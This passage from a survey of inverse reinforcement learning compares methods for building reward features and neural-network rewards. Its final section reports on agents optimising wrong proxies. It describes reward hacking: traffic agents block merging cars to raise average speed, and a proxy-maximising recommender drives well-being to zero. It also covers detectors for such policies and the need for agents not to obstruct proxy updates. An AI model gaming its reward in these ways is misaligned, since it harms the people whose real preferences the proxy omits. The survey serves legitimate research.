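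Choi and Kim attribute FIRL's longer list to its tree, which puts each state in exactly one leaf, whereas several of BNP-FIRL's composites can apply to the same state. If ten atomic features each add their own amount to the reward, ten composites are enough, but a tree may need a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations of features. This cannot be the whole explanation here, because FIRL could have represented the true reward exactly with a three-leaf tree, and its search failed to find one.

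BNP-FIRL also did better than FIRL on the highway driving task, with 31 atomic features and 200 steps of optimal driving to learn from. It did slightly worse than GPIRL, but both recovered rewards close to the true one.

### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Choi and Kim then studied behaviour whose true reward was unknown. They used records of 500 trips, averaging 2.27 miles, by 10 San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. The atomic features described the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of the turn onto it. Each trip had its own destination, but all the trips shared one set of features and weights. Each method learned from four fifths of the trips and predicted the remaining fifth, and this was repeated until every fifth had been predicted once.

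| Method | Turns predicted | Route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set from how often drivers used each feature | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum entropy, atomic features | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian, atomic features | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL | 86.28% | 48.70% |

Composite features improved on the best weights-only method by 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for routes. The standard errors on the two route figures are 0.70 and 0.92, so the gain there could be partly chance. With the same atomic features, the Bayesian method beat maximum entropy by more than 4 points on each measure, so the choice of behavioural model and prior mattered more on these trips than the composites did. Choi and Kim did not run FIRL or GPIRL, because neither adapts easily to trips with different destinations. The percentages are not comparable with those from Pittsburgh,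 which come from different trips and features.

BNP-FIRL found nine features for the taxi drivers, and these are six of them.

| Weight | Feature |
|---|---|
| −2.40 | hard left turn |
| −1.98 | highway, not a secondary street, limit not below 20 mph, not a soft right turn, not straight on |
| −1.38 | speed limit above 40 mph |
| −0.27 | highway |
| −0.12 | speed limit of 20 to 30 mph |
| −0.11 | primary street |

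All the weights are negative because every segment carries a penalty until the driver arrives. The second feature penalises turns on a highway other than a soft right, which drivers make to take an exit ramp. Part of this feature is redundant, since a highway is never a secondary street. Six of the nine features are a single atomic feature or its negation, which is consistent with the small gain from composite features.

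The weights also imply that these drivers avoid fast roads. The penalty for driving straight along a one-way highway segment with a limit above 40 mph is 1.65, compared with 0.23 for a one-way primary street segment with a limit of 20 to 30 mph. Choi and Kim attribute this to the short trips, but the atomic features they list do not include segment length. Because the penalty applies per segment and highway segments tend to be longer than city blocks, some of the highway penalty may be a penalty on distance, which the learned features could not distinguish from an aversion to fast roads.

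### Every relevant atomic feature must be on the list

Trees, kernels and conjunctions all widen the reward class, but only to more functions of the atomic features, so two states with the same value on every atomic feature still get the same reward. A learner without the laptop on its feature list cannot distinguish a spot beside the laptop in room 2 from bare floor.

Choi and Kim call it a small assumption that an expert supplies every indicator that might influence the reward. Listing indicators takes less work than writing the composites, because FIRL, GPIRL and BNP-FIRL tolerate many irrelevant entries, so the person can include anything that might matter. The objectworld and highway experiments don't show how much harm results when the assumption fails, because the true reward in them was always a function of the supplied features. A longer list also makes it more likely that some candidate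 will match the demonstrations by accident, as colour 3 did.

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) extended the Gaussian process reward to robots with continuous movements. It met the same limit, because planning over a whole continuous space is too slow to repeat inside a learning loop. Its method instead examines the total reward only near each demonstration, and favours rewards under which small changes to the demonstrated path would sharply lower that total. The demonstrator therefore only has to be locally optimal, like a driver who takes an indirect route but handles every turn well.

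In one test the reward depended on the position of a simulated robot arm's tip, with a peak in the centre and four pits around it. A weighted sum could represent this reward when given 25 bump-shaped features spread over the area, but only the Gaussian process version learned it from the tip's coordinates alone. When good features were available, the weighted sum needed fewer demonstrations, since a larger reward class usually needs more. Levine and Koltun end by noting that the Gaussian process version still relies on supplied features to generalise to new states, and they call for better ways of constructing them. Their method also needs features that change smoothly, so it is poorly suited to the yes-or-no features that FIRL combines.

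### Features from the demonstrations themselves

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) avoids the list by deriving features from the expert's policy. If a policy is optimal, small changes to its parameters cannot increase the expected return, so the gradient of the return is zero. Because the return is linear in the reward, any weighted sum of rewards that make the gradient zero also makes it zero. These rewards therefore form a space, and a set of basis functions that span it serve as the features. Within the space, the algorithm picks the reward that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy. This choice is a convention, like Ng and Russell's margin, and the features need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

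Another way is to generate many candidates mechanically and keep a few. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) did this for simulated walking and running robots, whose states consist of measurements such as joint angles and speeds. The candidates are the measurements and all products of two or three of them, which gives 1,139 candidates for a robot with 17 measurements. The selection relies on the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability rises in line with its reward. Under that model, a feature that belongs in the reward should help predict how probable the expert's trajectories are.

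1. Estimate the log-probability of each demonstrated trajectory from how often its states, and its pairs of consecutive states, occur in the data.
2. Add some trajectories from a half-trained agent and give them low log-probabilities.
3. Score each candidate separately by how strongly its total along a trajectory goes with the log-probability.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and fit their weights by maximum entropy learning.

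The expert was a reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward. The table gives the average true reward that new agents collected after training on each learned reward. The AIRL method learns the reward as a neural network.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only, no products | 1,681 | 1,222 | 1,157 | 4,923 |
| Hand-made features | 1,095 | 975 | 1,233 | 4,991 |
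| AIRL | −1,189 | 1,289 | 1,856 | 5,264 |
| Selected features | 2,236 | 2,110 | 3,108 | 5,514 |
| Expert | 1,970 | 2,901 | 4,242 | 6,806 |

The selected features outperformed the other learned rewards on all four robots, using 10 to 20 weights compared with the neural network's 609. On three robots, the agents scored 19 to 27 percent below the expert. On Ant they scored above the expert, but the scores varied so much from run to run that the difference means little.

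For HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, the learned reward has 12 terms. The largest is 1.59 times the forward speed, which is what the true reward encourages. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled a coefficient on forward speed, the average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it instead, the average fell to 0.09. They present this as a benefit of a reward that people can read and edit. But the standard deviations were 0.10, 0.18 and 0.08, so the speeds overlapped a great deal. Some of the other terms are hard to interpret, such as 1.03 times one measurement times the square of another.

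Baimukashev and colleagues write that, unlike earlier methods, theirs does not assume that someone has supplied relevant atomic features, but the robot's measurements still serve as those features. The true rewards in these tasks include a penalty on the force the motors apply. Force is not among the measurements, so the learned reward relies on proxies such as joint speeds. Over the expert's own trajectories on HalfCheetah, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.78. The scoring step cannot distinguish a proxy from the quantity it replaces, because anything that reliably accompanies the expert's usual behaviour predicts that behaviour. The experiments used the same robots for learning and testing, so they do not show how well the proxies would work on a robot with heavier legs or on different ground.

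## Neural networks as reward functions, from 2015

FIRL, GPIRL and BNP-FIRL each need a special procedure to find composite features, but a neural network can learn them through ordinary training. Its early layers compute features from the inputs, and its last layer computes the reward, which is still a weighted sum of features. Training now changes the features as well as the weights.

Consider again the driver who speeds except near police cars. Let x be 1 when the car is speeding and y be 1 when a police car is near. A network can contain the unit

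h = max(0, x + y − 1),

which equals 1 only when both are true, and can output x − 2h, the reward that fits this driver. Nobody has to propose h. The network starts with arbitrary numbers in these formulas, and training moves them towards values that explain the demonstrations.

### Passing visit counts back through the network

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum entropy learning in its original form, which fits a vector of weights. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the vector with a network. The gradient for any number θ inside the network is

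Σₛ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂R(s)/∂θ,

where the sum runs over all states. The term in brackets is the same whatever form the reward takes. The last term is the rate at which the reward in state s changes as θ changes. In a weighted sum this rate is just the value of a feature, which gives back Ziebart and colleagues' difference in feature counts. In a network, backpropagation supplies it by working out the derivatives one layer at a time, from the output back to the inputs.

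One round of training goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the features of every state to get a reward for every state.
2. Compute the policy of a noisy planner under those rewards.
3. Follow that policy forward from the start to find how often it visits each state.
4. Subtract these expected visits from the demonstrated ones.
5. Pass the differences back through the network and adjust all of its weights.

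Suppose the demonstrator never speeds past the police, but the current model predicts three times per trip. The difference for that state is −3, so the update lowers the reward there by changing both the weight on h and the weights inside h. Those weights also affect the reward in other states, including ones the demonstrator never visited.

On objectworld, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations and that their network, which had two hidden layers, needed more to match it. The network also overfitted slightly more when they added irrelevant colours. The network's advantage was speed, because looking up a reward takes it the same time however many demonstrations it learned from, whereas GPIRL slows down as it stores more points.

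They then designed a harder test called binaryworld. Every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red, and a cell's nine features are the colours in the 3-by-3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. On this test, the network had lower regret than GPIRL and BNP-FIRL, both in the training grid and in new ones.

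GPIRL's kernel assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, and binaryworld violates that assumption. Changing one red cell to blue can turn the best reward into the worst, while two blocks with four blue cells each can differ in eight of their nine cells and have the same reward. GPIRL therefore needs data on most of the 512 possible blocks. Wulfmeier and colleagues estimate that BNP-FIRL would also need a separate conjunction for each block. But they built this test to favour a method that can count, and it does not show how often people's preferences have this structure.

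In a final experiment, they removed the prepared features. The input recorded only which object, if any, was in each cell, and a five-layer network had to learn spatial relations from that. With enough demonstrations, its regret approached that of the version with prepared features. This weakens the requirement that a person list every relevant atomic feature, because nobody has to define "distance to the laptop" as long as the laptop appears on the map.

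### Learned features with fewer demonstrations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) presents a method meant to learn features from less data than a neural network needs. The method stacks two Gaussian processes. The first turns the supplied features into latent features, and the second turns these into a reward. The second kernel compares states by their latent features, so the model can place all the binaryworld blocks with four blue cells close together even when those cells are in different positions. The exact probability of the demonstrations is too hard to compute, so the method maximises a lower bound on it that also penalises complexity.

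With 128 demonstrations in binaryworld, states with different rewards were mixed together in the original feature space but formed separate clusters in the latent space. Both GPIRL and the deep version did well in the training grid, but the deep version had much lower regret in new grids. It also beat GPIRL on objectworld and highway driving. Jin and colleagues did not include a neural network in these tests, so it is unclear from them whether the deep version needs fewer demonstrations than a neural network.

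### Sampling in place of planning

Wulfmeier and colleagues' training loop computes a policy and its visits over every state in every round. That is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and contact forces that nobody has modelled. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with samples. They use costs, so a trajectory τ has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, and they estimate Z from M trajectories drawn from a known distribution q:

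Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for q producing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is poor when q rarely produces low-cost trajectories, because these contribute most to Z. The ideal q would be proportional to exp(−c), but c is still being learned, so guided cost learning improves q and c together.

1. Run the robot's current controller a few times and add the trajectories to a pool.
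2. Adjust the network to lower the cost of the demonstrations relative to the pooled trajectories, giving more weight to pooled trajectories with a low cost and a low q.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, using simple models of the robot's movement fitted to the same runs, and go back to step 1.

Hand-written features limit what a cost function can look like. The distance to a goal, for instance, changes gradually as the arm moves. The networks in the simulated tasks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and learned from 20 to 40 demonstrations, so they could fit the data with very irregular costs. Finn and colleagues restored some of the lost structure with two penalties, where cₜ is the cost at step t of a trajectory:

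Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²  and  Σₜ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

The first penalty is for sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls. The second applies only to demonstrations and is based on the assumption that a person makes steady progress towards a goal. Finn and colleagues describe it as making the cost fall at every step, although their printed formula only penalises rises of more than 1. In a simulated task, the arm failed to put a peg in a hole when they left out the first penalty. The second improved results in three of four settings. Both penalties are assumptions about the reward's form, and the second would be a poor fit for a task like stirring, which has no end state to approach.

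They also taught a real robot to place a plate in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. Their hand-written cost for the plate task had produced a motion forceful enough to crack a plate. The pouring score is the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup. The table compares the controller that guided cost learning trains alongside the cost to a new controller trained afterwards on the finished cost.

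| Task and form of cost | Controller trained with the cost | New controller, finished cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | not reported |

The pouring results support using the larger reward class, since the simpler cost function failed completely. But the fall from 84.7 to 34 percent weakens the usual reason for learning a reward, which is to reuse it. Finn and colleagues write that on complex tasks the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. The cost network also relied on visual features that a separate network had already extracted from the camera images. Their attempts to learn a cost directly from pixels failed because too many cost functions fitted the demonstrations.

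### Rewards for changed dynamics

A reward that works in one environment can fail in another because it has absorbed facts about how the first environment works. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this failure and proposed a remedy. Their method, AIRL, trains a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to produce steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert is

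D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where f is a network and π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s. Training ideally ends when the agent acts exactly like the expert and D is ½ everywhere. At that point f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the expert's own probability of taking action a. Such an f is a valid reward in the training environment, but it rewards the expert's actions instead of what they achieved. If the expert turned left in a maze because the gap in the wall was on the left, f rewards turning left, and continues to do so after someone moves the gap to the right.

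This ambiguity is called reward shaping. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the current and next states, and Φ is any function of state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which no action can change because s₀ is the starting state. A learner therefore cannot distinguish the true reward from a shaped one using demonstrations alone. Shaping becomes harmful when the learned reward is a function of state and action and the environment later changes, because the reward still depends on where each action used to lead.

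Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network h captures the shaping, and a designer then discards h and keeps g as the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, the outcome of every action is deterministic, and training reaches its optimum, then g provably equals the true reward plus a constant.

The proof also requires the dynamics to connect every state to every other through a chain of linked states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. Suppose g differs from the true reward by some shaping. Since g depends only on the state, the shaping in a state must be the same whichever action the agent takes, so all the states it could move to next must have the same Φ. Linked states therefore have the same Φ, so Φ is the same everywhere and the shaping only adds a constant.

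A chessboard on which the agent must move one square up, down, left or right each turn does not meet this condition. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no chain links the two colours. With γ at 0.9, a learned reward could then add 0.9 on black squares and subtract 1 on white ones without changing the optimal policy. In a new environment where the agent can stand still, it could stay on a black square and collect the extra 0.9 at every step. Allowing the agent to stand still during the demonstrations would have prevented this by linking each square to its neighbours.

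Fu and colleagues tested the idea in small random environments with 16 states, where the state-only version recovered the true reward. When they changed the transition probabilities, an agent using this reward performed optimally, while an agent using a reward that depended on both states and actions did little better than one acting at random. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, no method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently.

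In their hardest test, they trained a reward on a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130. Copying a policy learned on the intact robot scored −59. The learned reward therefore transferred, but the robot scored less than half of the 316 it reached when trained on the true reward.

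Restricting the reward to states protects against changed dynamics, but it can lower performance when the environment stays the same. In an unchanged environment with a running robot called Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for AIRL with actions included and 1,811 for the expert. A likely reason is that the true reward on such tasks often penalizes motor force, which a function of the state alone cannot represent exactly.

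The theorem also does not apply to the example of the rug and the laptop. Moving the laptop between rooms does not change the effects of the person's actions, but it creates a kind of state that did not exist in room 1, bare floor beside a laptop. Recovering the true reward for every state in room 1 gives no information about the reward for this new state.

### A basis without planning

In 2017, Metelli and colleagues took a different approach to the features with their compatible reward method, which starts from the fact that an optimal policy has a policy gradient of zero. A reviewer of the paper noted that the method needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a planner. Guided cost learning and AIRL, by contrast, have to keep improving an agent while they learn the reward.

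The method first works with Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. The policy gradient is an average of Q(s, a) times the gradient of log π(a|s), so setting it to zero gives one linear equation on Q for each parameter of the policy. With 500 observed pairs of state and action and a policy with 10 parameters, there are 10 equations on 500 unknowns, which leaves at least 490 independent solutions. These are the features of Q. The second step turns each one into a reward feature with the Bellman equation,

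r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected Q at the next step).

The demonstrations thus rule out very little by themselves, and the method picks among the remaining rewards by convention. Metelli and colleagues tested the method on a taxi grid, a linear control problem and a hill-climbing car, and report that agents learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. Faster learning is useful to someone who wants the same behaviour in the same environment, but it is weak evidence that the reward is right. Fu and colleagues point out that shaping can also speed up learning, and a shaped reward may stop working when the dynamics change.

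### Route choices in Google Maps

The experiments above used small worlds or a few dozen demonstrations. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) compared reward forms on a far larger set of real choices. They treated the world's roads as a graph with about 200 million states, and described each edge, a move from one road segment to the next, by properties such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Their data came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation, and they kept 10 million trips from other dates for evaluation.

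They compared four reward functions: a weighted sum, a network with two hidden layers of 18 units, a separate number for every edge, and the network's output plus the edge's number. All four started from a hand-tuned baseline, which favors fast routes and penalizes things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives results in nine metropolitan areas for the learning algorithm that did best. A match means the highest-reward route was exactly the one the person took, and overlap measures how much of the two routes coincided.

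| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Driving: match | Driving: overlap | Two-wheelers: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none learned | 40.34% | 65.66% | 45.06% |
| Hand-tuned baseline | none learned | 42.74% | 68.23% | 44.75% |
| Weighted sum | 3,900 | 45.52% | 69.65% | 49.43% |
| Network | 144,000 | 46.26% | 69.55% | 50.00% |
| Number per edge | 360 million | 49.26% | 70.95% | 54.08% |
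| Network and number per edge | 360 million | 50.30% | 70.86% | 55.64% |

For driving, the network matched 0.74 percentage points more trips than the weighted sum, but its overlap was slightly lower. Learning a separate number for each edge gained 3.74 points. The paper's significance tests compare learning algorithms, not reward forms, but with 360,000 evaluation trips the standard error of a difference in match rates is about 0.12 points, so the network's gain is probably real. The gain also depends on the algorithm: with a planner that always picks the best route, the network was no better than the weighted sum for driving. Replacing that planner with a model of noisy choice raised the weighted sum's match rate by about 3 points, four times the gain from using the network. The pattern was the same in the San Francisco taxi data.

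The numbers for individual edges work because they can account for anything constant about a place, including features that nobody recorded. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the learner gave that edge a large positive reward to cancel the error. That correction applies only to that edge, and Barnes and colleagues note that these parameters are useless outside the region where the learner fitted them. Even the other forms of reward lost accuracy when applied to a new region.

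The final worldwide model used the combined reward and raised the share of exact matches for driving from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, the 16 percent relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The evaluation was offline and used the same roads as the training data. It measured agreement with the routes people took, so it cannot give the regret under their true preferences. Since the trips came from people using navigation, some people were probably following the app's suggestions, and a model can score well by reproducing those suggestions. The network was also small and received features chosen by engineers, so the study did not test what a large network could learn from raw maps or images.

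### More freedom, more rewards that fit

Room 1 shows why a larger reward class needs more varied data. A weighted sum can split the penalty of 5 between the rug and the laptop in any proportion, but the parts must add up to 5. A network that receives both features doesn't have this constraint, so it can set the penalty to 5 when both are present and to 0 when either appears alone. This is the kind of conjunction required in the police example. A learner with this reward walks past the laptop in room 2 and loses 6.

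Demonstrations from both rooms are enough to determine the weights in the weighted sum, but not the rewards in the network. Room 2 shows only that the laptop alone is worse than the rug alone by 5, so penalties of 8 and 3 fit as well as the true 5 and 0. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a room with only a laptop or only a rug, and more crossings of the same two rooms would not help. With 20 yes-or-no features, a weighted sum has 20 numbers to learn, while a fully flexible reward has a separate value for each of about a million combinations. Real networks infer most of these values by generalising, but how they generalise depends on their architecture and training as well as on the demonstrations.

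Using a neural network also does not remove every error in the form of the reward. If passing the laptop carries a single penalty however many steps it takes, the reward for a step depends on whether the person has already passed it. A network that takes only the current position as input cannot express that, however large it is.

Errors are also harder to find by reading the reward. Anyone reading BNP-FIRL's four composites on objectworld could see that it had picked up an irrelevant colour, but nobody could find that by looking through thousands of network weights. Fu and colleagues could plot the reward for their maze because a position there has only two coordinates, but they had to judge the four-legged robot's reward by the behaviour it produced. Some rewards with far more parameters can still be checked by reading them. Barnes and colleagues found the Nottingham gate and similar mistakes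 by looking up the largest edge numbers on a map, which is possible because each of those 360 million numbers belongs to one place.

The extra freedom does not always produce better behaviour either. In Baimukashev and colleagues' comparison, AIRL's network performed worse than a short list of selected features. Networks did help in the pouring task, where no almonds reached the cup under the simpler cost function, and in binaryworld, where the reward depends on a count.

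## How agents behave when the learned reward is wrong, from 2017

A learner can predict a person's actions almost perfectly and still have the wrong reward, as in the rug and laptop examples. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans argued that this is a general danger of inverse reinforcement learning, because the data contain only actions, so training does not test whether the inferred preferences are correct. They collected cases in which a modest mistake about a person leads to a large mistake about what the person wants. Later researchers studied how an agent behaves when it acts on a wrong reward.

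### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

Most of the cases in the essay concern the behavioural model. If a learner wrongly assumes that someone could have taken an action, it may conclude that they strongly preferred not to take it. It may also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this has to find another reason for the trip, such as a liking for walks. When the data are videos, the learner also needs a definition of an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow is evidence about the pilot's values, and an off-the-shelf action classifier will implicitly settle whether to count it.

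Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has 9 days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. Alice waits until day 9, whereas a rational person would do the task on day 1 if R outweighed the loss and otherwise would never do it.

She may still care about the task if she discounts hyperbolically, which means giving a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + kd). Suppose k is 1, R is 2.5 and the reward arrives the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last day, not working is worth 0, so she works.

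One learner in the simulation assumed that Alice was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that R was too small to make the work worthwhile. When she finished on the last day, its average estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value, because it attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care. The first learner's reward class contained the true reward, so extra features would not have helped it.

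The essay's example about long-term plans does involve the reward's features. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that concludes this person loves boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99 percent of the days. A learner with the right goal could predict every day correctly, but small errors in its model of how the tasks lead to the goal may bring its accuracy below 99 percent. The wrong reward, which includes the boring task as a spurious feature, then fits better. The goal may also be missing from the data. For example, web records will show a student reading course notes but are less likely to show the exam or internship that the reading led to.

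One objection is that real behaviour has more detail than this. The way a student works through the notes suggests an exam, so the right reward should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but note that, in language modelling, models that treated text as a simple chain of words had predicted it better than models built on grammatical trees, contrary to what linguistic theory would suggest. This example shows that a model closer to the real mechanism can predict worse, but not how often this happens with preferences.

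### Leaving out something the person values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed how much harm an agent can do by acting on an incomplete reward. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A constraint limits which combinations of attribute values are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. The robot changes the world gradually, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as the constraint permits.

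If the robot settles in any state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed portion of the shared resource to increase a listed attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the original state was not the best one for the proxy and the robot would not have settled there.

One example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement, because well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, and none can fall below 0.

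| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Anyone who stopped testing midway would conclude that the proxy works well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why utility rises and then falls using sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of the constraint it uses up. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so moving resources towards revenue raises utility. At the midway point all four sensitivities are equal, and every later move lowers utility.

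The general theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising the proxy then eventually reduces the person's utility to any given level, however low.

The result depends most on the shared constraint. If lowering well-being freed nothing that the robot could use to increase revenue, the robot would have no reason to lower it, and the proof would fail at its first step. The amount of harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If diversity and well-being could not go below 4 in the example, maximizing the proxy would give a true utility of 19.7, which is better than at the start. The robot does net harm only if these two attributes can fall below 1.

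Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any rise in the proxy then raises true utility, as long as the proxy values the listed attributes as the person does. But the robot may have no way to raise the proxy. In the example, the resources are fully used at the start, so revenue plus engagement cannot rise while diversity and well-being are fixed at 7. It is also hard to make a robot avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed.

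The person could instead replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the person can react, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise listed ones, then optimizing a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is certain to raise true utility for a while. The person has to update the proxy before true utility stops rising, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for the person to react and must not obstruct the updates.

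Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step the person lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the example, revenue and diversity first move to 5 each, which raises true utility from 16 to 18. Engagement and well-being then move to 5 each, which raises true utility to its maximum of 20.

These remedies require a person who knows the whole utility function but cannot pass all of it to the robot. Someone who has never thought about laptops would not know to list them. The theorem also assumes that the proxy and the true utility both rise with each listed attribute, so it does not cover every reward that inverse reinforcement learning can produce. A learned reward can penalise something harmless, as it did with the rug. The 2026 paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's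 paper among works on limiting optimisation power, which in the example would mean stopping near the midway point.

### Stronger agents on hand-written proxies

The recommendation example suggests that a stronger optimiser can do more harm than a weaker one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated tasks. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on a true reward they had also defined. They measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

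| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Feature | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for poor health too small | Weight | No | No |
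| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Feature | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Survival without shooting replaces score | Feature | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Feature | Yes | No |

As networks grew, the true reward fell for only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but for three of the four with wrong features and the one with the wrong scope. This fits the view that errors in a reward's structure are more dangerous than errors in its weights, though nine proxies chosen by the experimenters cannot establish how often each kind of error lowers the true reward.

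The clearest case is the traffic proxy that replaced commute time with average speed. The agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never let them join. The cars already on the motorway outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the stopped cars never reached their destinations. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition, and they warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted it.

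In the epidemic task, the agent set the level of social distancing for a simulated city. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they did so when people could see few signs of infection, and the proxy did not penalize the political damage from that. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced a patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units, and it prevented fewer than that.

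A wrong proxy could also be harmless. In Riverraid, agents trained to survive without shooting earned more points as their networks grew, since those that survived longer passed more checkpoints. But some found a bug that let the plane sit still at the start of the level. For the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but over longer training it rose at first and then fell, as in the recommendation example.

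The proxies did not look obviously bad beforehand. When Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, the two correlated positively in most cases, including cases where optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. The correlation was negative only for the traffic proxy that used average speed. So the positive correlation that Baimukashev and colleagues found on the expert's own runs is only weak evidence that a strong optimiser would behave well.

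Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked. They measured how often each detector scored a bad policy higher than a good one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing. The tabulated results ranged from 45 to 89 percent, and each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five proxies.

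The experiments show what agents do with a wrong reward, wherever it came from. But people wrote these proxies, so the experiments cannot show which wrong rewards inverse reinforcement learning produces or how often.

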